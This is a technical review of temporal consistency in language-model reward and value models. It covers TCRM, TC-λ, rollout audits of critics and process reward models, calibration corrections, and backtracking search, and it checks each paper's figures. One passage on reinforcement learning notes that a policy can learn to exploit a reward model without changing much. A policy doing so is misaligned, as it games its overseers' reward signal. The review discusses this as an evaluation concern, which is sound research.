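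His tests across datasets show that a raw gap can be misleading. He trained TCRM models on three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. On the Skywork test pairs, the model trained on Skywork had a gap of 1.23 and a final accuracy of 92.1%. The model trained on UltraFeedback had a gap of 0.45 and a final accuracy of 83.1%, and the one trained on HH-RLHF had a gap of 0.52 and a final accuracy of 73.4%. An auditor who chose the model with the smallest gap would have rejected the most accurate one. A likely reason is that a model gives less extreme scores on unfamiliar text, which leaves less room for early and late scores to differ.

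Good early rankings don't require a small gap either. The comparison included ImplicitPRM, which scores a text by how much training on the preferences raises its probability under a language model. This gives a running total at every token without any consistency loss. ImplicitPRM had a larger gap than TCRM on all six Qwen3 sizes, but beat it at the halfway point on three of them. Its final accuracy was lower than TCRM's on all six, at 78% to 84%.

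RewardBench 2, one of two outside benchmarks that suggest how much the added consistency helps, tests whether a reward model picks the best of several finished answers on subjects such as factual accuracy and safety. TCRM scored higher than the ordinary model on Qwen3 8B (53.2 against 47.4), Qwen3 32B (74.4 against 73.4) and Llama (68.1 against 67.3). It scored lower on Qwen3 14B (71.1 against 72.2), even though it had cut the gap there from 5.16 to 0.85. Nikulkov describes TCRM as consistently ahead at larger scales, which the 14B result contradicts.

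ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, and its F1 score balances success on flawed solutions against success on correct ones. A Llama-based TCRM model trained on mathematics, with labels only for final answers, had an average F1 score of 44.9 out of 100. The best ImplicitPRM model scored 43.2. TCRM trained on the general Skywork preferences scored only 23.7, so the training data mattered far more than the consistency losses. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5. TCRM is at a disadvantage on this benchmark because it predicts how the answer will turn out, while the benchmark tests whether the work so far is correct.

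### The paper's own test of the condition

Nikulkov also tested directly whether TCRM's early scores equal the expected final score. He divided each answer into 100 relative positions and computed three statistics at each: the average of r(k) − r(K), the average of that difference squared, and the correlation between the remaining change, r(K) − r(k), and the current score. He did this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

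The first statistic shows early scores that are too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, with both biases shrinking as the text gets longer. A perfect predictor would produce the same pattern, because the answers are grouped by how they ended, and preferred answers tend to have turned out better than their openings suggested, while rejected ones tend to have turned out worse. Averaging the two curves would measure drift better, since each pair contributes one answer of each kind, but the average would still use relative positions, which depend on an answer's final length.

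The mean squared error falls steadily along the answer, as it should. It doesn't reach zero at the end, because the score often jumps at the end-of-text token. Nikulkov considers this natural, because the answer could still continue and add something right or wrong until that token appears.

That explanation works only when the ending is a surprise. Suppose an answer looks complete, the policy has a 95% chance of stopping there, and continuing would lower the final score by 2 on average. A correct score just before the end is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 below the score for stopping, so stopping should raise it by only 0.1. A larger jump after a predictable ending would be a fault. The language model's probability for the end token would show which jumps follow predictable endings. This distinction matters because a constant offset in the earlier scores shows up only at the last step.

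The third statistic, a correlation that should be zero, is the strongest evidence against TCRM. It was positive for both groups of answers, so high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further, which means the early scores were too moderate. Nikulkov concludes that the scores only approximate conditional expectations and that the model doesn't fully use the text it has processed.

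Splitting by outcome can't easily explain this positive correlation, because for a good predictor the split usually makes the correlation more negative. In the algebra example, successful runs scored at 0.9 after one step rise by 0.1, and those scored at 0.3 rise by 0.7. Failed runs with the same scores fall by 0.9 and 0.3. In both groups, runs with higher scores rise less or fall more, so the correlation is negative. The positive correlation therefore probably reflects a real fault, and the split may have hidden part of it.

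One possible cause is that the early scores lag behind their target during training. The preference loss keeps spreading the final scores apart, which moves the target for the early scores further from zero. If the early scores lag, they will be too moderate when training stops. Nikulkov trained for a single pass through the data with a lookahead weight of only 0.01, which would allow such a lag, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

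All three statistics pool many prefixes, so opposite errors at different prefixes can cancel. The continuations also come from the dataset, so the audit doesn't test the reward model on continuations from a policy that writes differently.

In one of the paper's examples, a TCRM model based on Qwen3 32B scored an answer to a question asking for the capital of Italy. The score fell after the words "It is" and rose sharply when "Rome" appeared. Nikulkov finds this intuitive, since the model scores direct answers higher. But almost any competent policy that has written "It is" will write "Rome" next, and the martingale property rules out a sharp rise that is this predictable. A consistent model's score would already reflect the likely "Rome" after "It is", and would fall only by the amount due to the wordier style.

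### What consistency costs

Nikulkov varied the weight on each added loss, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the results for the lookahead loss alone.

| Lookahead weight | Final accuracy | Halfway accuracy | Gap to final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 11.41 |
| 0.003 | 92.4% | 65.6% | 4.45 |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% | 2.13 |
| 0.03 | 92.0% | 80.3% | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 66.8% | 1.74 |
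| 0.3 | 88.4% | 73.5% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 72.8% | 68.4% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 79.7% | 65.4% | 0.48 |

Consistency improves with almost no loss of accuracy up to a weight of about 0.03, but higher weights reduce accuracy. The model trained with a weight of 1 has the smallest gap of these eight models but is also the least accurate on finished answers. Its early scores are worse too, with a halfway accuracy 9.5 points below that of the model trained with a weight of 0.01. The uneven pattern at high weights suggests that individual figures vary considerably between training runs.

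The smoothness loss has a similar limit. At a weight of 3, halfway accuracy was 82.1% and final accuracy was 91.5%. At a weight of 10, these fell to 76.7% and 87.3%.

The lookahead loss can damage the final score even though training treats that score as fixed. This protects the final score only partly, because the same weights produce every score, so a change that brings the early scores closer to the final one also alters the final one. The loss is easiest to reduce if the final score depends on little that the opening doesn't already reveal, and a reward model that ignores the second half of an answer will score the answer inaccurately.

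The paper's evidence on this protection is contradictory. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy fell faster when training could also move the final score, but his tables show the opposite. At a weight of 1, final accuracy is 72.8% in the table labeled as using fixed targets and 83.8% in the table for the version that moves both scores. The second version is also ahead at every other weight except 0.01, where it is 0.1 points behind. Either the labels or the conclusion must be wrong. The trade-off holds either way, since both versions reach very small gaps at high weights and both lose accuracy.

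A good result on a check means less when the developers trained the model to pass it, much as with Bellman residual minimization in the control experiments. An auditor of a TCRM-style model needs its accuracy on finished answers as well as the gap, and preferably an ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison.

### The reward model as its own target

Apart from the accuracy figures, these results compare early scores with the reward model's own final score, so a closer match can't show that the final score is right.

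Nikulkov used TCRM in reinforcement learning, where faults in the final score could matter. He trained Llama 3.1 8B with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that needs both a reward model and a value model, and used one frozen TCRM model as both. This cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The trained policy got similar scores from a separate reward model, and its KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how much its token probabilities had changed, was 26% lower.

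In another version, a small trainable add-on turned the TCRM reward model into the value model. A Gemini 3 Pro judge preferred the resulting policy's answer on 33.7% of prompts and the conventionally trained policy's answer on 34.3%. The rest were ties or cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

These results show that TCRM's early scores are good enough to train with, but not whether TCRM makes reward hacking more or less likely. Nikulkov did not measure hacking, and the separate reward model could share some of the first model's mistakes. A smaller change in the policy might reduce the opportunity for hacking, but a policy can learn to exploit a reward model without changing much.

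### Training on real outcomes

Maystre and colleagues use a similar method with a safer target. Their models predict the category of a text, such as the topic of a medical abstract, and the last prediction has to match a real label. A model that gave every text the same score would be perfectly consistent but would predict those labels poorly.

The usual way to train such a model, which they call direct cross-entropy, is to use the true label as the target at every token. Their alternative, TC-λ, uses a blend. At the last token the target z is the true label. Working backward, the target at each earlier token is

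z(t) = λ z(t+1) + (1 − λ) p(t+1),

where p(t+1) is the model's own prediction one token later and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the label passes back unchanged, which is direct cross-entropy. With λ = 0 each prediction moves towards the next one and only the last prediction sees the label. At λ = 0.95, the target looks about 19 tokens ahead on average.

A model can learn more from the same data when it is trained for temporal consistency. Maystre and colleagues prove this for a simple random process with several layers of W states each. Each run moves to a random state in the next layer at every step and ends in one of two outcomes. To estimate the chance of an outcome from a given starting state, the direct method uses only the runs that began there. The consistency method averages its estimates for the states in the next layer, which draw on runs from every starting state. With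 enough data, its expected squared error is W times smaller than the direct method's.

That proof depends on runs from different starting states later reaching the same state. This can't happen with text, because each prefix contains its whole history, so two answers that differ in their first word never share a prefix again. If a model stored a separate estimate for every prefix, the two methods would give identical results. Any benefit for text must therefore come from the network giving similar prefixes similar estimates. Maystre and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't strictly apply to language models and rely on experiments instead.

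TC-λ improved accuracy in the experiments, mostly early in the text. On medical abstracts with 23 possible topics, a 125-million-parameter model trained with TC-λ chose the right topic 33.7% of the time after 4 tokens, compared with 30.5% for direct cross-entropy. On complete abstracts, the figures were 81.8% and 81.1%. Direct cross-entropy needed a model about ten times larger to match TC-λ on the medical abstracts. On complete texts, TC-λ did better on three of the four datasets and slightly worse on the fourth. The best λ for complete texts was between 0.8 and 0.98, so the most accurate models were trained partly on consistency and partly on the real outcome.

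Maystre and colleagues then trained a verifier for answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They sampled 32 answers per problem from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each problem. After 8 tokens, the TC-λ verifier ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one almost 70% of the time, significantly better than direct cross-entropy. They then started 2N answers, used the verifier to drop the lower-scoring half after 10 tokens, finished the rest and picked the one it scored highest. For a given accuracy, this took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than the comparison methods, which finish every answer they start.

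The verifier's probabilities don't match the policy's success rates, however, because the training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the algebra example, the policy succeeds 60% of the time from A. In balanced data, the success rate is 50% at A, and 0.857 and 0.222 at B1 and B2 instead of 0.9 and 0.3. A verifier that learned these numbers perfectly would score A at 0.5, but its scores one step later would average 0.54 over the policy's real choices. It would have a Bellman error of −0.04 and underrate A by 0.1, but it would still rank every prefix correctly, which is enough for dropping weak answers early.

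Nikulkov adapted TC-λ to preference pairs by replacing the true label with the reward model's final score. With λ at 0.95, this version raised accuracy halfway through the answer to 71.7% on Llama and 86.3% on Qwen3 14B, compared with 84.7% and 88.7% for TCRM. These results compare two ways to predict a model's own final score. They don't test the original TC-λ, whose main advantage is that it uses the true label at the end.

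*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal differences (TD) to train a process reward model for mathematics. It reports an average absolute TD error of 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a conventional model, and presents this as better temporal consistency. This is weak evidence, because a less informative model also has smaller TD errors. The paper also says the method raises low scores and lowers high ones, which by itself shrinks the differences between scores.

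The training target raises a further doubt. As published, it gives each correct step a reward between 1 and 2, adds the discounted next score, and caps the total at 1. With one-step targets, every correct step before the last therefore has a target of exactly 1, whatever the next score is. This trains the model to judge whether a step is correct, but a model that did so perfectly would fail the consistency condition. The method still improved results in practice, by up to 6.6% when choosing among finished solutions and by up to 23.7% when guiding a search through partial ones.

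### Consistent rankings and best cases

Other researchers use "consistency" for conditions that conflict with the martingale one. Xie and colleagues call a reward model score-consistent if, whenever one complete answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other answer's prefix of the same length. They argue that such a model would lead a step-by-step search to the highest-scoring answer.

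No informative forecast can meet this condition. In the algebra example, both B1 and B2 lead to some answers that succeed and some that fail. Comparing a success from B2 with a failure from B1 requires B2 to score at least as high as B1, and the opposite comparison requires B1 to score at least as high as B2. The two prefixes must then have equal scores, although their true chances of success are 0.3 and 0.9. Ties like this also undermine the argument about search, which requires the best next step to score strictly higher than the others.

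In practice, Xie and colleagues trained on a looser version. They cut the answers in preference pairs at random points and trained the reward model to score the preferred answer's prefix higher. Rashid and colleagues had used the same kind of training, and they prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores equals the log-odds that the first prefix is the start of the preferred answer.

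A preference reward model trained on prefixes predicts the log-odds that the finished answer will beat its rival. That is a meaningful forecast, but it isn't the expected final score. Suppose a prefix leads equally often to answers scored 3 and −1, and its rival always scores 0. The two answers beat the rival with probabilities 0.953 and 0.269. The average is 0.611, or 0.45 in log-odds, while the expected final score is 1. The model would correctly output 0.45 and still show a Bellman error of −0.55, because it averages probabilities while the check averages scores.

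Xie and colleagues found that training for score consistency alone did harm. They used several search methods to steer two Llama models and had GPT-4 judge how often the steered answer was at least as good as the unsteered one. The table gives this rate for three of the methods with the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Search method | Original reward model | Trained for score consistency only | Full method |
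|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing token by token | 61.7% | 56.0% | 62.3% |
| Choosing 30 tokens at a time | 68.0% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| Best of 64 finished answers | 71.7% | 67.0% | 77.7% |

The version trained only for consistency did worse than the original reward model in 11 of 12 comparisons across both models and six search settings. Its outputs were also less varied. When asked for a recipe, one steered model produced broken, repetitive phrases.

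The full method, called SP-PRM, adds a second reward model trained on complete answers. It discards any pair of openings that the second model ranks the other way, and gives more weight to pairs on which that model is confident. This removes cases where a poor opening happened to lead to the preferred answer. SP-PRM beat the original reward model in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The version without the filter did worse than the original, so the gain seems to depend on selecting which openings to learn from. SP-PRM also significantly improved score consistency in reward models of every size tested. After training, the preferred answer's opening scored higher in more than 55% of pairs at 5 tokens and about 65% at 50 tokens.

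Much of the gap between these rates and TCRM's higher 88.9% comes from the data. When Nikulkov trained and tested a TCRM model on HH-RLHF, it reached only 66.1% at the halfway point and 72.5% on complete answers. People's choices in that dataset are harder to predict, whether the answers are partial or complete.

A third rule scores a prefix by its best possible ending. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a model so that each prefix has the same score as its best next token:

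V(prefix) = max V(prefix + token).

This suits a search that can find the best continuation, but it gives little information about what an ordinary policy will write. In the algebra example, success is possible from every prefix, so A, B1 and B2 would all score 1. The martingale check makes sense only for models that predict an average. An auditor who applied it here would find no error at A but errors of +0.1 at B1 and +0.7 at B2, even if the model had learned its rule exactly.

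### Reading solutions with parts removed

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of a reward model's input and recorded how its score changed. By "consistency" they mean a solution's coherence and fit with the question, not consistency over time. Their reward models judge the correctness of mathematical solutions and didn't learn from preferences. One of their tests is still relevant to unfinished answers because it deletes the second half of a solution, leaving a prefix.

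They also used the reward models to choose the best of several sampled solutions after each change. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four problem sets, for a strong language model with 16 solutions per problem and a weak one with 8.

| What the reward model reads | Strong model (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) | Weak model (Llama 3.2 1B) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |
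| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

For the weak model, selection by the first half of the steps kept 7.8 of the 10.4 points gained by using all the steps. The reward model in that column was trained only on whether complete solutions were correct, much as an ordinary preference model is trained only on complete answers. Its early scores were still clearly useful, so early scores from such models need not be near-random. A weak model's solutions probably differ in obvious ways from the first steps, while the reasons people prefer one chatbot reply to another may be less visible. For the strong model, selection by the first half kept almost none of the gain, but the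 whole gain was only 2.1 points.

The results don't fully support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models depend little on the question. A written solution usually repeats the numbers and the goal, so removing the question removes little information. Supplying the wrong question makes the text contradict itself, and doing so eliminated the entire benefit of selection for the weak model.

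The tests of score changes have a different limitation, which is that they ignore the direction of the change. Xu and colleagues measured the absolute change in score when they removed part of the text, and found that deleting the second half often changed the score more than deleting the first. A large change is not in itself a fault in a value model, since the second half of a solution may contain the mistake that ruins it. Detecting drift requires the average signed change, which Xu and colleagues could have calculated from the same data because they had 32 solutions for each question, all sampled from one policy.

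## Comparing value models and process reward models with sampled continuations

A rollout audit measures value error directly by having the policy finish a prefix many times and comparing the average final score with the model's score for that prefix. This is practical for text because feeding a prefix back to the policy restores the same situation. The auditor must also be able to grade the finished answers, so the audits below all use mathematics problems, where a program can check the result.

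If the true chance of success is p, the average over n continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is about 0.03 for 256 continuations, 0.04 for 128 and 0.18 for 8. The noise also adds p(1 − p)/n to the mean squared error, so with 8 continuations even a perfect model can appear to have a mean squared error of 0.03. Forcing the policy to answer at once takes less compute than letting it finish, but it measures a different chance of success, because the policy can't complete its work.

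### An early audit of a critic

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) audited the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO). They first released the work in 2024, and the largest model they used, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath, is now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

One study split solutions to competition problems into steps, sampled 256 continuations from each step, and counted the value model's score as correct if it was within 0.05 of the continuations' average result. The model's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It often gave high scores to steps that almost never led to a right answer, and low scores to steps that almost always did.

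Estimates from nine continuations per step were correct 70% to 90% of the time. Nine continuations can give only multiples of 1/9, so if the true chance is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and neither counts as correct. Such high accuracy is possible only if the outcome was nearly settled at most steps, with a true chance close to 0 or 1, and those steps should be easy for a critic.

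The team also sampled five next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the best one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training.

The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad's group suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there, while later steps vary more. A test that compares each score with the final result could easily miss this growth. The expected squared error is p(1 − p) plus the squared value error, and p(1 − p) shrinks as the outcome becomes settled. If the value error is 0.1 at a prefix with p = 0.5 and 0.3 at a later prefix with p = 0.95, the expected squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.14 even though the value error has tripled.

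Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, didn't show that anything was wrong either. It is the share of the variation in final results that the scores account for, and for these critics it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which the team took as a sign of good training. A critic can reach that level just by recognizing which problems are easy. If half the problems have a 0.95 chance of success and half have 0.05, a critic that scores every step with its problem's success rate has an explained variance of 0.81, even though it can't rank two steps of the same solution.

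VinePPO drops the critic and estimates each step's value from nine fresh continuations. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster overall for the larger model and 3 times faster for the smaller. Only the value estimates differed between the two methods, so the critic's errors were limiting PPO's training.

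### Changes in value between points of an answer

For training, the change in a score can matter more than its level. With Wang and colleagues' settings, PPO gives a token more credit than the next one exactly when the critic's score rises after the first of the two. If the critic gets the direction of the change wrong, PPO reverses their relative credit.

Their October 2026 paper on Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) checks these changes. At each of five points in training, the policy, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, generated eight answers to each of 64 problems. The team sampled 128 continuations at each of nine places in every answer, from 10% to 90% of its length. The total across two training methods was about 5.9 million continuations. Choosing places by relative length is harmless here because fresh continuations estimate the true value at each prefix.

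In the trigonometry example, the PPO critic's score rose by 0.036 after the false claim that almost eliminated the chance of success. Across all intervals in which the sampled value changed, the critic's score moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

No critic could score 100% on this test, because many of the sampled changes are small enough to be noise. At p = 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.06. But noise can only pull the accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain a figure below 50%. By the end of training, the critic seems to have been wrong about the direction of change slightly more often than right. The two checkpoints aren't perfectly comparable, since the share of intervals with any sampled change fell from 67.5% to 48.6%.

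TPPO changes the form of the critic's output. By Bayes' rule, when a policy writes one more token, the log-odds of success change by

logit V(next) − logit V(now) = log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ],

where logit V means the log-odds of V. In the algebra example, 75% of the successful runs from A factor the equation, compared with 12.5% of the failed runs. The ratio is 6 and its logarithm is 1.79. Adding this to the log-odds of 0.41 at A gives 2.20, which corresponds to the correct value of 0.9 at B1.

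The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability. Like an ordinary critic, it learns only from final results, but each token's number affects every later probability, so errors at all later positions help to correct it. The design doesn't guarantee consistency, because a running sum can produce any sequence of probabilities. Wang and colleagues accept that the learned numbers may not match the true ratios.

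To isolate the effect of this design, the team held the policy fixed and trained three critics on its answers. The standard critic got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time when trained with squared error and 50.7% when trained with cross-entropy. The TPPO critic, also trained with cross-entropy, got it right 52.7% of the time. On intervals where the sampled change exceeded one standard error, the three critics scored 51.2%, 51.1% and 53.9%, in the same order. The TPPO critic's gain of two or three points still left it only slightly better than chance. In full training runs, its gain over PPO was larger, 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, but each critic was then scoring answers from a different policy.

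The paper also reports a gain of 15 to 20 points on a second measure, which compares the sign of the advantage (the final result minus the critic's score) with the sign obtained from rollouts. This gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because any score strictly between 0 and 1 gives a right answer a positive advantage and a wrong answer a negative one, however inaccurate the score is. The measure therefore depends mainly on whether scores stay inside that range, as TPPO's always do, and on how often the sampled value exactly equals the final result.

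TPPO also produced better policies than PPO, with average gains across seven mathematics tests of 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Part of the gain came from the cross-entropy loss, since a standard critic trained with it also beat the PPO baseline, though by less. On new competition problems, TPPO's scores were closer to the rollout values than PPO's at every position, but its errors still grew towards the end.

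### Process reward models that overestimate success

Park and colleagues audited process reward models with fewer continuations per prefix but a wider range of policies. Six language models each wrote eight solutions per problem, and the team sampled eight continuations from every prefix. The problems came from the standard MATH500 set and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

Their main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open model. The table gives its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean score and mean success rate across groups of prefixes with similar scores. "After" means after the team's correction.

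| Model writing the solutions | MATH500: before | MATH500: after | AIME: before | AIME: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

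Before correction, overestimates made up between 71% and 99% of the mean squared error, depending on the language model and problem set. Some of this may not be a fault, because the model comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose process reward models judge whether the current step is correct, not whether the policy will succeed. The gap between step correctness and the policy's chance of success would be widest for weak policies and hard problems, which is roughly where the team found the most overestimation.

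The correction is a small add-on to the process reward model, which the team trained on rollouts from 500 other problems. It predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For a quantile β, with sampled success rate s and prediction r, the loss is

β × max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − s).

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The best prediction is therefore low enough that the sampled rate exceeds it about 90% of the time.

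With only eight continuations per prefix, the quantiles also include sampling noise. Even if every prefix of some kind has a true success probability of exactly 0.5, the number of successes in eight continuations varies, and the 10% quantile of the sampled rate is 0.25. More continuations would bring it closer to 0.5.

The "after" columns use the predicted median, which needn't satisfy the consistency condition even if the model learned it perfectly, because the condition applies to averages. Suppose a third of the continuations of a prefix lead to a state with a 0.9 chance of success and the rest to states with no chance. The median of those chances is 0, but the consistent score is their average, 0.3.

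Low calibration error can also come from scores that carry little information. Llama 3.2 1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a model that scored every prefix at zero would probably match the 0.004 error in the table. Park and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of calibration measures. The correction also doesn't help on every measure, contrary to their claim that it helps consistently. When every score group counts equally, the error for Qwen 2.5 7B on MATH500 rose from 0.098 to 0.123 after correction.

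Overestimates have practical costs when scores decide how much computing to spend. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this is 44 attempts at p = 0.1 but only 2 at p = 0.9. A problem with a true chance of 0.1 and a score of 0.9 would get 2 attempts, which give a 19% chance of at least one success instead of 99%. Something close to this happened on MATH500, where the uncorrected scores allotted about one attempt per problem out of a possible 64, and Llama 3.2 1B solved 22.8% of the problems. With corrected scores, it used 64% of the attempts and solved 46.2%, compared with 47.6% when it used all of them.

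Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, address another problem with predicting a few separate quantiles. The predicted 60% quantile can fall below the 50% one, which is impossible for a real distribution. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions of single numbers, the optimal way always keeps the numbers in order. They enforce this order by training a network whose output is convex in its main input and using the slope of that function as the prediction. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross. A user can also ask for any quantile without retraining.

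Averaged over the same six language models, the method cut expected calibration error by 69.5% on MATH500 and 51.6% on AIME. The team's version of quantile regression cut it by 47.1% and 25.2%. That comparison favors optimal transport for two reasons. The team scored its own method by the mean of the predicted distribution and quantile regression by the median, and one of its measures, mean squared error, rewards predicting the mean. Its version of quantile regression also trained only one layer on top of a fixed model, whereas Park and colleagues adjusted the model itself. The uncorrected errors differ between the two papers, so their results can't be compared directly.

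Large errors remained on unfamiliar problems. For the R1-distilled Qwen model on AIME, calibration error fell from 0.770 to 0.423, which is still far too high for setting a budget. Optimal transport can also increase error. With a different process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, it raised the mean squared error for Qwen 2.5 7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216. Ma and colleagues accept that the correction can't fix a model that ranks prefixes unreliably. The method does suit consistency checks, because the condition applies to quantities like the mean of the predicted distribution.

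### Early prediction for coding agents

Rollout audits become impractical when each continuation is a long series of tool calls. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fix real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One attempt by Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, used about 3 million tokens, including text that the model reread at each turn. At that rate, 128 continuations from an early prefix would take roughly 400 million tokens. A single finished attempt is a poor substitute, since its result has a standard error of 0.5 when the probability of success is 0.5. The team therefore tested whether the scores helped to choose among attempts, rather than measuring the accuracy of individual scores.

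The Contextual Early Reward method shows a judge model several unfinished attempts at the same task. The judge scores them all on one weighted list of criteria, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or checked its edits. The list draws on lessons from earlier tasks. Because the scores are used only to compare attempts within a group, they can all be too high or too low by the same amount without affecting which one is chosen. If that amount changes from one stage to the next, the scores will fail a consistency check even though they rank every attempt correctly.

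The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when each method picks one of eight attempts.

| Selection method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands critic, first 60 steps | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Contextual Early Reward, first 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Always picking a successful attempt if there is one | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The OpenHands critic, a value model trained with temporal-difference targets, did little better than chance on one model and slightly worse on the other. The critic had learned from different agents, and Yao and colleagues suspect that it didn't transfer well, so the result doesn't show that such training fails. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a consistency-trained critic will be useful for a new policy.

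Many of the scores in the table aren't early, because some candidates had already finished. At 60 steps, all candidates were still unfinished in only 188 of the 500 tasks for Nemotron and 17 for Qwen. The 20-step results are a better test. On tasks where all candidates were unfinished at that point, the method solved 62.9% for Nemotron, compared with 61.1% for the best method that reads complete attempts. For Qwen, it solved slightly fewer than the best such method, 63.7% compared with 64.8%.

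The team also used a version of these scores as the reward in training. Among pairs in which one attempt passed and the other scored lower, the scores agreed with the final tests 60.9% of the time. Chance limits how high this figure can be for any forecast. If two prefixes have true chances of success of 0.6 and 0.5, and exactly one of them succeeds, it will be the better one only 60% of the time. Without rollouts, this kind of bad luck can't be distinguished from errors by the judge.

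### How errors compound when scores steer the text

A small scoring error can do more harm when the scores also choose the text. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyze a search that picks each next token with probability proportional to

P(token) × V(prefix + token),

where P is the language model's own probability. With exact values, this produces successful answers in the same proportions as sampling complete answers and discarding the failures, but often at far lower cost. In the algebra example, the search would factor the equation 75% of the time, which matches the share of successful runs that do so.

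Their first example uses sequences of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely, and a sequence succeeds if it contains no *c*. Suppose the value model is exact except that it scores a prefix 10% too high when it ends in *a*. The search picks *a* over *b* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, that gives about 5,240 *a*'s, while successful sequences average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The search therefore almost never produces a typical successful sequence, although no score is more than 10% off.

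A consistency check would detect this fault if the auditor looked at relative errors. The expected next score is 5% above the true value of the current prefix, so the Bellman error is +5% of the true value after an "a" and −5% after a "b". The absolute error would be too small to notice at most positions, because with 100 letters left the true value is (2/3)^100, or about 2 in a billion billion.

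The same paper proves that consistent scores don't have this problem, even when they are wrong. At each step, the search multiplies the language model's probability by V(next) / E[V(next)]. If the scores are consistent, E[V(next)] equals V(now), so the intermediate scores cancel over a complete sequence and leave

V(final) / V(start).

When the scores are consistent, only the error in the final score affects which sequences the search produces. If they are inconsistent, each step contributes a factor of V(now) / E[V(next)], and these factors multiply. Consistency is therefore useful in practice even when the scores are inaccurate. Rohatgi and colleagues add that there is no particular reason to expect a value model trained on rollouts to be consistent.

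Their remedy, VGB, lets the search delete tokens as well as add them. From the current prefix, the weight for going back one token is V(now), and the weight for each next token is its probability times the score of the resulting prefix. At prefix A, a correct model gives a weight of 0.6 to going back and a total of 0.6 to going forward, so the search does each half the time. With the faulty model that scores A at 0.8, the search goes back 57% of the time. The backward weight and the total forward weight are the same two numbers used in the one-step consistency check, so a positive Bellman error makes backtracking more likely.

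Backtracking works because the search enters an overestimated prefix too often but also leaves it too often by the same factor, so the two effects cancel in the long run. The team proves that if every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the true value and the final scores are exact, the distribution of finished answers can be made as close as desired to the correct one. The number of moves per answer grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square in an improved version, whereas ordinary generation needs one move per token.

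The guarantee concerns relative error, and the paper proves that a limit on absolute error isn't enough for any efficient method. The criterion in the VinePPO audit, a score within 0.05 of the true value, limits only absolute error. If two prefixes have true chances of 0.01 and 0.04, a model that scores both at 0.025 meets this criterion but loses the fourfold difference that the search needs.

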